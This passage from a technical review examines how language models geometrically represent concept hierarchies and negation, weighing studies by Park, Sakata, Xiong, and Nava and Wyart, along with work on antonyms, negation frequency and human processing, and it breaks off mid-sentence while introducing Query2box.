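Park and colleagues tested this on every WordNet concept that covers at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a Google model, which gave them 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words by looking for a direction along which those words cluster tightly and lie far from the rest of the vocabulary. Then they computed readings for the 30% they had held out. In theory, the readings should be 1 for these words and 0 for random words, and for most concepts the averages were close to both values. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also had readings of about 0, so the method doesn't produce the result from an arbitrary list of words.

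They also calculated the effect of adding a vector. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for individual pairs often changed by a factor of about three. These changes don't depend on the prompt, because each is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether the model ever makes such an addition by itself.

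Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the step to its child. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The measured cosines were close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, and the nouns gave similar results in LLaMA-3-8B.

### The same shapes for feelings and nonsense

An early version of this work won a workshop prize in 2024 but had few controls. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from running the original code on two other sets of words. One set divided emotion words into groups such as joy, sadness and anger. The other contained five "categories" of unrelated things, such as toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. Both sets produced right angles and tidy polytopes like those for animals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq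 and colleagues, adds a theoretical argument and reports the same shapes in an untrained matrix of random output vectors.

The high number of dimensions partly explains these patterns. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, which makes that standard deviation about 0.022, so almost any two unrelated concepts will look perpendicular. Random points also form polytopes easily. Three of them form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and a fourth will almost never fall inside it. One reader of the LessWrong post drew random words from Gemma's vocabulary and still got the shapes, though the corners were closer to the centre than for animals.

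Room alone can't explain the right angle between a parent and the step to its child, though. If the two vectors $p$ and $c$ were unrelated and equally long, the step $c - p$ would contain $p$ with a minus sign, and its cosine with $p$ would be about −0.71. To get 0, one also needs the child's words to be among the parent's. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with invented categories. Suppose a model has only six words and at least as many dimensions. Whitening can then make all six word vectors perpendicular to one another and equally long. Call any three of the words "bleggs" and one of those three a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its words, then along the three bleggs' directions

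$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \big(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = (1, 0, 0),$$

and $\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{lant}}$ and $\|\ell_{\text{blegg}}\|^2$ both equal $\tfrac13$. The step from blegg to lant is therefore exactly perpendicular to blegg, although the categories are meaningless. (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses the sum of the three words where it needs the average, but the point survives the correction.) Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far more than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular. In so many dimensions, however, the argument still holds approximately.

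### What better controls leave standing

In a reply on LessWrong, Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the published paper has several. He also disputed the plot for emotions, which seemed to show sadness perpendicular to the difference between sadness and joy. The plot had not used a vector for joy. When he estimated one, the cosine between sadness and that difference was 0.68, so they are not perpendicular as the plot suggested. But the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, so the two are almost unrelated. This supports the critics' broader complaint, since one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. According to the critics, Park and colleagues answered that "sad" and "joy" needn't oppose each other, because some contexts make both likely.

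One of the new baselines replaces each concept's parent with a random concept, and the cosine moves far from 0. But unrelated vectors give about −0.71 anyway, which weakens this evidence. A stricter baseline shuffles the output vectors among the words but keeps the lists of words, so that a "parent" might contain dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist and diamond, and its "child" the first three. The cosine is still close to 0, as the blegg example predicts. Park and colleagues derive the same result in an appendix.

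To separate the effect of the words' meanings from the effect of concepts sharing words, they then drew 70% of the words independently for each concept, so a bird word could contribute to the bird vector but not to the animal vector. With shuffled vectors, such a word has nothing in common with the animal sample, and the cosine fell to around −0.2, about nine times the standard deviation for random directions. With the real vectors, it stayed near 0. Evidently, a bird word missing from the animal sample still has a full component along the animal vector, because it resembles the animals in the sample.

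With this control, the right angles still count as evidence of hierarchy, as do two other findings. Category vectors work on held-out words, and sibling concepts such as bird and mammal have similar vectors, but not after shuffling. (Park and colleagues expect this overlap to cause problems for sparse autoencoders.) The polytopes have no comparable control and so far provide very little evidence. Exact right angles may not be essential, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a coarse-to-fine arrangement of concepts without them, from how often words appear near each other.

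### From child to parent across the layers

Output vectors exist only for single tokens and are used only at the end of the network, so they don't show how a model represents a multi-token name like "Babe Ruth" or how it processes "Tokyo" in its middle layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied both in four models from the Llama and Qwen families.

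Take the prompt "Tokyo is part of", which a model should continue with "Japan". In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in layer 12, and the activation at "Japan" in layer 21. The computation between the two is complicated, but for small changes to Tokyo's activation it behaves almost like multiplication by a matrix. They calculated that matrix for eight examples and averaged the results to get a map

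$$o \approx W s + b$$

from the child's activation $s$ to the parent's activation $o$. Running the map backwards turns the activation for "Japan" into a direction at layer 12 that marks things belonging to Japan. To find a new child's parent, they choose the direction that has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

The data covered locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and included only facts the models already got right. Sakata and colleagues estimated the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example training on the other continents and testing on Asia and Africa. The maps generalised to new branches, but they did not supply the knowledge of which children belong to which parent, because each new parent still needed its own direction, built from examples of its children.

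The causal test subtracted the old parent's direction from the child's activation at every layer and added a new parent's. An edit succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. The test also applied the edits to unrelated items at the same level of the hierarchy, to measure how many correct answers became wrong. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Method | Correct parent | Successful edits | Unrelated answers spoiled |
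|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| Standard linear classifier | 55 | 35 | 19 |
| Child-to-parent map | 75 | 56 | 21 |

The map's accuracy was below 2% in all four models when the parent labels were shuffled. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits using random directions of the same size succeeded in 0.14% of cases. Parent concepts can therefore be decoded from the middle layers, and their directions affect the output.

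This measure of success is lenient, however, because an edit counts if the new parent beats the old one, even when a third answer beats both. In another set of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent ranked first among all the answer choices 31% of the time, up from 1% before the edit. Results also vary widely between models. For organisms, the only domain that is clearly about kinds of things, the map found the right parent in 75–90% of cases, but edits succeeded in 65% of cases in Llama 3.2 3B and only 12% in Qwen3 14B. The parent is easy to decode in Qwen3 14B, yet these directions have little effect on its answers. Perhaps the model uses the information in a form that the linear map misses.

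Sakata and colleagues found something close to a separate set of category directions for each domain, with a similar arrangement within each set, rather than one "is a kind of" direction that works for every domain. A map estimated on one domain could often be used to identify the right parent concepts in another, but edits based on it mostly failed there.

### Does changing the parent change the grandparent?

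If a model represents a hierarchy consistently, changing Tokyo's country from Japan to France should also change its continent from Asia to Europe, while changing the country to China should leave the continent as Asia. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent, then queried the model about each level separately. In one case, after they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model scored Northern Africa above Western Asia as its region and Africa above Asia as its continent.

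Across the locations in Llama 3.1 8B, edits that should have left the continent unchanged did so in 85% of cases. Edits that should have changed the country, region and continent changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Because the continent changed about twice as often as the country, in many cases the model can't have derived the new continent from a new country. The direction for Morocco probably already contains a component for Africa, as it would if narrow concepts were sums of a broad concept and further steps.

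Sakata and colleagues caution that the rates describe each level separately. They don't establish that any single edit rewrote a whole branch, or that the change passed upwards one level at a time. Tokyo is also a part of Japan, whereas a robin is a kind of bird, and the success of such edits varied with the domain and the model. The ancestor test is therefore suggestive evidence at best about how models represent robins and birds.

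### Concepts as regions

Bo Xiong's *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* treats a concept as a region of the space instead of a vector. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction and a threshold, which divide the space in two. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold, and one concept is a kind of another if its region lies inside the other's. For example, birds have feathers and lay eggs. Eagles do both and also hunt, so points in their region must meet one more condition, and the region lies inside the one for birds.

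Since real words don't fall neatly on one side of each cut, Xiong uses a graded score. Let $\pi_A(m)$ measure how strongly concept $A$ points along attribute $m$, with each concept's list of values scaled to length 1. The degree to which $A$ is a kind of $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\, \sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))},$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\phi(x) = \log(1+e^x)$. The score is a weighted average of how well $A$ satisfies each attribute, and the attributes that matter most to $B$ get the most weight. With only two attributes, feathers and hunting, let bird be $(1, 0)$ and eagle $(0.71, 0.71)$. Then "an eagle is a bird" scores 0.67 and "a bird is an eagle" scores 0.62. The order is right, but the margin is small.

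Xiong tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five WordNet domains. GPT-4o generated the attributes and labeled which concepts have them, so the labels treated as correct come from another language model. Attribute directions separated the concepts fairly well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 78–83% for animals, plants and food and 70–75% for events and cognition, compared with 45–50% for random directions. For the hierarchy itself, the inclusion score ranged from 57% to 77% and beat a simpler method based on averages in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain.

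The regions are also supposed to support logical operations, but the examples of this are less convincing. The union of dog and wolf gives "predator", "animal" and "canine", which are reasonable broader categories. But the intersection of horse and zebra gives "horse", "pony" and "stallion", even though nothing is both a horse and a zebra. The operation seems to have returned words similar to its inputs, mainly the first.

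Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, retested the inclusion score on two smaller models, Phi-2 and Pythia-70M. It identified hierarchical relations correctly in 34–56% of cases, where random guessing gets about half. In their own method, each word owns the region of final activations in which it scores highest. The region has a centre, which is half the word's output vector, and a weight, which in most current models is a quarter of that vector's squared length. One word dominates another to the degree

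$$\text{weight}_1 - \text{weight}_2 - (\text{distance between centres})^2.$$

This method was right in 45–92% of cases. But the distance is the same in both directions, so which of two words is placed above the other in the hierarchy depends only on which has the longer output vector. Length may simply reflect how common a word is, and broad terms like "animal" tend to be more common than narrow ones. The method also did better on animals in Pythia-70M, a tiny model, than in Phi-2 (92% against 73%), which is a little suspicious. Comparing words of equal frequency would help show whether frequency explains these results.

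Xiong defines intersection and union for regions, but no operation for "not". Negation would be easy to add for a single attribute, since the complement of the half-space with feathers is the other half-space. A concept with several attributes is harder to negate. Something can fail to be a bird by lacking feathers, by not laying eggs, or both, and no intersection of half-spaces covers all these cases while excluding birds.

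## What word statistics teach about hierarchy and about negation

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart trace the hierarchy in a language model's output vectors to how often two words appear near each other in text. Their theory covers only hierarchy. Long before, researchers had asked whether similar counts could capture negation, and most were pessimistic.

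### From counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart begin with word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the probabilities of the two words separately. If words appeared independently of each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_i P_j$. The theory measures the departure from this:

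$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

$M_{ij}$ is 0 when two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 when they do so three times as often, and −2 when they never do. It can't exceed 2. Earlier work showed that a simplified version of word2vec's training fits vectors so that their dot products match these numbers as closely as possible.

The solution uses the eigenvectors of the matrix $M$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by $M$, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, and its eigenvalue measures how widely the words spread out along that coordinate. If the vectors are limited to 300 coordinates, those are the 300 with the largest eigenvalues.

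Nava and Wyart assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the two words are in WordNet, counted in "is a kind of" links, and that it is positive and falls as the distance grows. Real word pairs scatter around any such average, and the theorems ignore the scatter. The proofs also need a regular tree, in which every category has two subcategories down to the same depth. (They extend to larger numbers, as long as all the categories at one level have equally many.)

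Averages from English Wikipedia fit the assumption well. They fall roughly exponentially with the distance $d$:

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}.$$

This curve implies that a word and its direct hypernym appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, and two words with the same direct hypernym about 1.2 times as often. Words four links apart appear together only about 1% more often than chance predicts.

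By the first theorem, every eigenvector can take one of two forms. It may give the same number to all the words at one level of the tree, so it reflects only how general a word is. Or it may contrast the two branches below a single category, with opposite signs on the two branches and zero for every word outside them. This follows from symmetry, since any word outside the animal branch is as far from "bird" as from "fish", so a positive number on one and a negative number of the same size on the other cancel out.

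The second theorem orders the eigenvalues. The largest belongs to a pattern in which all the words have the same sign. The main contrast below a broad category has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main contrast below a narrower category. After the same-sign pattern, the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues therefore separate the large branches of the taxonomy, and later ones separate smaller and smaller branches.

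### A tree of seven words

In an example tree, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. The fitted curve gives $f(0) = 1.967$, $f(1) = 0.572$, $f(2) = 0.166$, $f(3) = 0.048$ and $f(4) = 0.014$. Multiplying a list of seven numbers, one per word, by the matrix replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all seven, where each weight is $f$ of the distance between the two words in the tree.

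Give "bird" the number 1, "fish" −1 and the other five words 0. The sum for "bird" is

$$f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80,$$

and the sum for "fish" is −1.80. "Animal" is one link from both, so its sum is 0, and the same cancellation gives 0 for the rest. The list has come back multiplied by 1.80, which is its eigenvalue.

For the broader contrast, give "plant" the number 1, "flower" and "tree" 0.87 each, and the animal branch the same numbers with a minus sign. "Organism" gets 0. The sum for "plant" is now

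$$\big(f(0) - f(2)\big) + 2 \times 0.87 \times \big(f(1) - f(3)\big) = 1.80 + 0.91 = 2.71.$$

For "flower" it is 2.36, again 2.71 times the starting value of 0.87. The extra 0.91 comes from "flower" and "tree", which appear near "plant" more often than "bird" and "fish" do. A broad contrast gets a larger eigenvalue because it has more words on each side to reinforce one another. The complete list for this tree follows.

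| Eigenvalue | Words on one side | Words on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | All seven | None |
| 2.71 | Plant, flower, tree | Animal, bird, fish |
| 1.80 | Flower | Tree |
| 1.80 | Bird | Fish |
| 1.73 | Organism, and slightly plant and animal | Flower, tree, bird, fish |
| 1.20 | Plant, bird, fish | Animal, flower, tree |
| 1.06 | Organism, flower, tree, bird, fish | Plant, animal |

Vectors with only two coordinates would keep the top two rows. They would separate plants from animals, but "bird" and "fish" would have identical vectors.

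### The theory against real vectors

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart counted pairs of words up to 16 positions apart in Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They computed word2vec-style vectors of 2,048 numbers directly from the matrix. They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each word at the top. For each tree, they measured how much the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors overlapped with the space that the curve predicts. They compared spaces because tied eigenvalues, such as the two values of 1.80 above, leave the individual eigenvectors undetermined.

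The overlap was well above the level measured after shuffling the vectors among all the words. It also exceeded a stricter baseline that shuffled the 15 vectors only within each tree. The output vectors of Gemma 2B, whitened using Park and colleagues' method, passed the same tests.

The match with Gemma is stronger evidence than the match with the word2vec-style vectors. The word2vec-style vectors come from the same matrix that supplied the curve, so their match mainly confirms that ignoring the scatter does little harm. Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text, and nothing in the method forced them to agree. But the theorems require only a similarity that falls with distance in the tree, so a model that learned its taxonomy another way, for instance from sentences like "A robin is a bird", would presumably show the same coarse-to-fine order. Establishing that co-occurrence is the cause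 would require training models on text with altered co-occurrence and checking whether the geometry changed. The match was also much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of Llama 3.2 1B, so the theory describes the output vectors better than the activations that lead up to them.

Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and repeated Park and colleagues' test for right angles. The step from a parent concept to its child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, though with more variation than in Gemma. They used independently drawn words, so shared words can't fully account for the result. The right angles still indicate hierarchy in the vectors, but they are no longer a reason to think that the model has a special mechanism for it.

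Before counting, Nava and Wyart removed every word, including "not", that WordNet doesn't list as a noun. "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" therefore added the same amounts to the matrix, and the taxonomy still emerged.

### Why opposites look alike

Putting "not" back would not obviously help. Nothing is both a bird and a fish, yet the two words appear together more often than chance predicts, so their vectors are similar. The problem is worse with adjectives. Things that can be hot can usually also be cold, and people discuss both in the same sentences. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that the nearest neighbours of "small" in GloVe include "large" and "big" as well as "tiny" and "little". *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites later work that found the same limitation in the vectors of transformers, the type of network behind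 today's language models.

Word vectors can still encode the difference between two opposites when their cosine is high. The cosine sums over all the ways in which two words are alike, and "hot" and "cold" are alike in nearly every way. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that ordinary word vectors contain information that a trained network can use to separate opposites from synonyms. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) separated the two with an average precision of 0.66–0.76, but only after adding information about known opposites. So word statistics distinguish opposites to some extent, though much less clearly than they distinguish plants from animals.

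"Not" is a harder case than "cold" because it can accompany almost any word. If it appears near "bird" and "fish" about as often as the words' frequencies predict, both entries in the matrix are close to 0, and neither shows what "not" does to the word it precedes. Counting the contexts of a whole negated phrase runs into the problem of opposites again, since "is barking" can follow both "a dog" and "no dog".

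### The likeliest alternatives to a negated noun

The last two examples come from Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017), who argue in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* that the similarity is useful. In logic, "This is not a dog" allows the thing to be anything else, from a wolf to a screwdriver. But in conversation it suggests something one might mistake for a dog, so a wolf is a much better guess than a screwdriver.

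The researchers paired 50 nouns with possible alternatives and asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible it was that someone would say "This is not an X, it is a Y" or "There is no X here, but there is a Y". The cosine between the two nouns' vectors, derived from a corpus of 2.8 billion words, correlated with the average ratings at 0.86 for the first frame and 0.89 for the second. The researchers' own average ratings correlated with the other people's at 0.89 and 0.93, so there was little room for improvement.

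These correlations make the method look better than it is. The researchers had dropped more than half of the pairs because raters disagreed about them, and about a third of those left in each frame were unrelated nouns like "broccoli" and "firm", which nearly everyone rated low. Still, the result holds within most of the other kinds of pair. It also fits a later finding in *Composing Conversational Negation* (2021) that operations that turned a word into something like a mixture of everything else produced alternatives that correlated negatively with human judgements. The correlation became positive only after the method accounted for the contexts in which the negated word normally appears.

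Cosine similarity doesn't capture the fact that negation rules out the negated word. The noun most similar to "dog" is "dog", with a cosine of 1, so the method ranks "This is not a dog, it is a dog" above every sensible continuation. Kruszewski and colleagues included such pairs at first but dropped them because the ratings were so erratic. They acknowledge that synonyms, of which their data had very few, would cause the same problem, as in "This is not an automobile, it is a car". The method would need a separate rule to lower the ranking of words too similar to the negated one, and they suggest such a rule but don't test it.

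Ettinger's results for BERT fit this division. BERT's top completions of "A robin is not a" were mostly words related to robins, including "robin" itself. A model that captured word similarity well but had no rule of exclusion would make this kind of error, though BERT may not have worked this way.

### Negation as a function

Suppose a model did give "not" a fixed vector $n$ and simply added it to the final activation. The score of each word $y$ would change by

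$$n \cdot \gamma(y),$$

whatever the rest of the sentence contained. "Bird" would lose the same amount after "A robin is not a" as after "A salmon is not a", although it is a wrong answer to the first and a perfectly good answer to the second.

Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, worked out a formal version of this argument. They divide a word's vector into a domain, such as colour, and a value within the domain, such as blue. Each word also has a matrix that describes its effect on other words. Something that is not blue still has a colour, so negation should leave the domain alone and reverse the value. It should also shrink the value, because "not bad" is fainter praise than "good". With one number for the domain and one for the value, the matrix for "not" is

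$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -\mu \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 < \mu < 1.$$

If $\mu = 0.5$ and "good" is $(1, 1)$, then "not good" is $(1, -0.5)$ and "not not good" is $(1, 0.25)$, which is positive but weaker than "good".

They then ask which simple models could behave like this. In the one they study, the vector for a phrase is a sum of two terms, in which each word's matrix acts on the other word's vector. For "not blue" this gives

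$$J\, v_{\text{blue}} + M_{\text{blue}}\, v_{\text{not}}.$$

The first term is already the desired answer, so the second must be zero for every word that could replace "blue". Therefore $v_{\text{not}} = 0$. On this account, "not" has no content of its own and only acts on the content of other words.

The same model fails when it gives the phrase a matrix by adding the matrices of its parts. "Not blue" should combine with "car" just as "blue" does, which would require the matrix for "not" to be zero as well, but that matrix has to be $J$. As a result, the phrase would slightly negate "car" as well as negating "blue". Hermann and colleagues repair the model by giving each word a weight that controls how far its effect spreads, and setting the weight for "not" to zero.

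All of this is argument, without experiments. Kruszewski and colleagues object that nobody knows how to obtain separate domain and value numbers from real text, and the scheme suits "blue" or "good" better than "robin", which has no obvious value to reverse. The proof of failure also applies only to a model that adds, because Hermann and colleagues deliberately left out nonlinear functions. It rules out one simple method for negation, of the kind that works for hierarchy, but transformers have nonlinear functions and may still handle negation another way.

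### How much negation models read

The figures on how often negation appears in English don't support the simpler explanation that models simply see too little of it. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) reports that 22.6–29.9% of sentences in general English contain a negation, a range that covers online reviews, conversations and books. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) quotes about 13% for biomedical papers and 9% for Wikipedia. These counts miss the negation in the meanings of ordinary words. Kornai's *Dyadic negation in natural language* examines a basic vocabulary of 1,200 words from which a dictionary can define all the others, and finds some form of negation in the definitions of about 12% of these basic words. Water, for example, is defined as having no colour, taste or smell.

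Negation is much less common in the datasets used to train and test models on particular tasks. In seven of the eight that Hossain and colleagues examined, only 0.8–16% of the sentences contained a negation. More importantly, a model could usually ignore it. They checked by hand whether deleting each negation would change the right answer. In three of the datasets, the answer stayed the same in more than 95% of cases, and in two others it always did. RoBERTa, trained on one of the three, scored 0.92 on questions with a negation that didn't matter and 0.67 on questions with a negation that did.

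Those datasets are a small part of a model's training, and this report has no comparable count for the general text that supplies most of it, but a similar imbalance seems likely there. A "not" early in a paragraph doesn't change the topic, so most of the words that follow are about as predictable without it. Any particular fact is also rarely negated, even though negation is common overall. Frequency can't fully explain the difficulty, because BERT failed to learn the rule even from Kassner and Schütze's artificial language, where negation was plentiful.

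### What word order and context add

The claim that co-occurrence gives a model hierarchy but not negation is an inference from separate lines of work. Nava and Wyart don't discuss negation, and the research on negated words mostly concerns vectors far simpler than those in a current model.

The inference looks safe for counts of word pairs. The phrases "hot, not cold" and "cold, not hot" contain the same pairs of words at the same distances, so a symmetric count like Nava and Wyart's is the same for both, however much text it covers. But a language model predicts each word from everything before it, in order, and the words that follow "It was hot, not cold" in real text differ from those that follow "It was cold, not hot". So the text does contain information about negation, but only in combinations of three or more words.

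Attention lets a model use such combinations. Hénot-Mortier (2024), in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, considers when the average of the activations at "not" and "tall" would equal the vector for "short". The activation at "not" would have to equal twice the vector for "short" minus the activation at "tall", so it would have to differ for every adjective. GPT-2, BERT and two other models of that generation did not meet this condition. This is weak evidence against them, because a model need not average the two words. GPT-2 can't meet the condition anyway, because its activation at "not" can't depend on an adjective that hasn't appeared yet, so any reversal has to happen at "tall" or later.

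More recent evidence counts against the strong form of the inference, that text prediction could never teach negation. Zhou and colleagues studied base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so that any negation mechanisms they found would come from learning to predict text. They found such mechanisms, although the models often gave the wrong answer.

Tan and Blanco tried to strengthen this kind of learning by training models to predict from one Wikipedia sentence whether the next would contain a negation. Even a linear classifier with about 6,000 examples did this better than chance. They then tested the models on other tasks, including CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations. The larger BERT's score on CondaQA rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the extra training used affixes like "un-" and "-less", but only to 48.3% when it used single words, of which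 "not" was by far the most common.

Tan and Blanco treat the advantage of affixes as a surprise. Affixes may have this advantage because words like "uncomfortable" tend to appear in particular contexts, as "bird" does. Co-occurrence alone would make "uncomfortable" a good guess after a sentence about a hot and crowded room, whereas "not" could follow a sentence about almost anything. Tan and Blanco didn't test this explanation, and a gain of three percentage points leaves most of the errors in place.

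## What "representing negation" can mean

If a model is given "The animal in the box is not a bird" and predicts that the animal is a robin, it may have missed the "not", applied it to the wrong words, or failed to identify what else the animal could be. It may also have done all three steps correctly and still treated the sentence as an affirmation. "Representing negation" can mean success at any of these four steps, and a test of one step often measures the others poorly.

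### Four tests of one sentence

| What the model has to do | A test | How a model could pass this test and fail another |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the cue | Decode from its activations whether the sentence contains a negation | It registers "not" but never uses it |
| Fix the scope, meaning the words the negation applies to | Distinguish the sentence from "The animal not in the box is a bird" | It links "not" to "a bird" but still expects a bird |
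| Represent the complement, or a likely alternative | Continue with "It is a ___" and prefer "salmon" to "robin" | It suggests a salmon but, asked whether the sentence is true of a robin, answers yes |
| Reverse the truth value | Judge the sentence false of a robin and true of a salmon | It checks for a bird and flips the answer, with no idea what else might be in the box |

Noticing the cue is the easiest test because the word is in the prompt. The test for scope uses two sentences with exactly the same words, so detecting "not" isn't enough to distinguish them. Scope also determines what remains true despite the negation. There is still an animal in the box, so "hammer" is a bad guess even though a hammer isn't a bird.

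Some models have passed one of these tests and failed another. Flan-T5 labeled almost every negated sentence false, so the cue must have affected its output, but the model didn't reverse the truth value. The word vectors that Kruszewski and colleagues studied ranked alternatives to "dog" well but did not exclude "dog" itself.

Researchers also disagree about what "not a bird" should represent. *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020) compares several proposals. Widdows and Peters remove the part of a vector that lies along the negated word's vector, much as amnesic probing erases a property. Hermann and colleagues keep the negated word's domain, since "not red" is still a colour. Rimell and colleagues train a network to turn an adjective into its opposite, which would not help with a noun like "bird".

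The complement and the likely alternative can be quite different. In *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) imagine a child who holds a finger very close to a sibling's arm and says "I'm not touching them." The claim is true because the complement of touching includes every gap, however small. But a parent in the next room would probably picture the children further apart.

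### Three harder phrases

In "Not all birds fly", the negation applies to "all". If $F(x)$ means that bird $x$ flies, the sentence means

$$\neg \forall x\, F(x),$$

and one penguin makes it true. A model that attached "not" to "fly" would get $\forall x\, \neg F(x)$, which means that no bird flies, and one sparrow makes that false. In both cases the model has noticed the cue and reversed something, so only a test of scope would reveal the mistake.

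"Not unhappy" has two negation cues, "not" and the prefix "un-". In logic, two negations cancel, but here they don't. Suppose moods run from −5 to 5, with "happy" above 2 and "unhappy" below −2. "Not unhappy" then covers everything from −2 up, including a mood of 0, which isn't happy. The negations don't cancel because "unhappy" is an opposite of "happy", and an opposite covers less than the complement, which here is every mood that isn't happy. Kornai illustrates the difference with someone on a ladder who hears "move up!" and wants to disobey. Moving down would disobey the order, but so would moving sideways or staying put.

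People don't take "not hot" to mean "cold", according to a New York University study of cursor movements, *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024). When the adjective was negated, the cursors of 78 people leaned toward the adjective's own meaning between about 450 and 580 milliseconds after it appeared, and toward the opposite meaning only from about 700 milliseconds. A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their ratings, behaved in much the same way.

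The researchers also recorded the magnetic fields produced by 26 people's brains as they read similar phrases. They trained a classifier to distinguish adjectives like "bad" from adjectives like "good" in phrases without "not", then tested it on phrases with "not". If the brain had turned "not bad" into "good", the classifier should have scored below chance. Instead it scored above chance at several points between 130 and 550 milliseconds. Another classifier could detect the "not" during this period, so the recordings contained information about both the "not" and the adjective's original meaning.

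Zuanazzi and colleagues conclude that negation weakens the representation of the adjective, but their evidence for this is more limited than their evidence against inversion. A classifier trained on both kinds of phrase did significantly worse on the negated ones only between 130 and 190 milliseconds (p = 0.04). The recordings also can't rule out a later inversion, because the adjectives were no longer distinguishable after 560 milliseconds, and people in the cursor experiment turned toward the opposite meaning later than that. But the final ratings do count against a complete inversion, so a benchmark that requires a model to treat "not hot" as "cold" would penalize the typical human reading.

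### If a concept is half of the space

Whether a complement is difficult to represent depends on the shape of the concept. A linear probe treats a concept as a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the birds are the points where $w \cdot h + b > 0$, the non-birds are the points where

$$-w \cdot h - b \ge 0,$$

which is the other half-space. In the earlier two-number example, the probe for "living thing" had weights $(2, -1)$ and gave the hammer a score of −5. With weights $(-2, 1)$, the same activation scores 5 for "not a living thing". Anyone who has a probe for birds therefore gets a probe for non-birds for free.

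However, the flipped probe detects things that aren't birds, which is different from detecting the phrase "not a bird". At the end of the sentence about the box, the model has just read the word "bird", so the activation may well score high for bird content, and the flipped probe would then give the wrong answer. The probe gives the right answer only if the model has already moved the activation across the boundary, and whether models do this is in dispute.

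A single half-space also describes most concepts only crudely. When a concept needs several attributes, as "bird" does in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, it is an intersection of half-spaces, and its complement is no longer a half-space.

### If a concept is a bounded region

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts are convex regions of a mental space. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) explains that in a convex region, any point between two instances of the concept is also an instance. For example, a shade between two reds is red. Gärdenfors supports the idea with experiments on colour and the argument that convex regions are easier to learn. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) extends the hypothesis to neural networks and develops ways to measure convexity in them.

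If language models store concepts in this way, there is an argument that negation must give them trouble:

1. Each concept is a bounded convex region.
2. When the model combines concepts, the result must be a region of the same sort.
3. One convex region can lie inside another, and the overlap of two convex regions is convex.
4. The complement of a bounded convex region is not convex.
5. So the model can represent "a robin is a bird" and "swimming bird", but it has no region for "not a bird".

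Boxes make a convenient example. Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020), in *Query2box*, use them to answer questions from a knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts such as "Hinton is a citizen of Canada". Each entity is a point, and the answers to a question are the points inside a box with centre $c$ and offset $o$:

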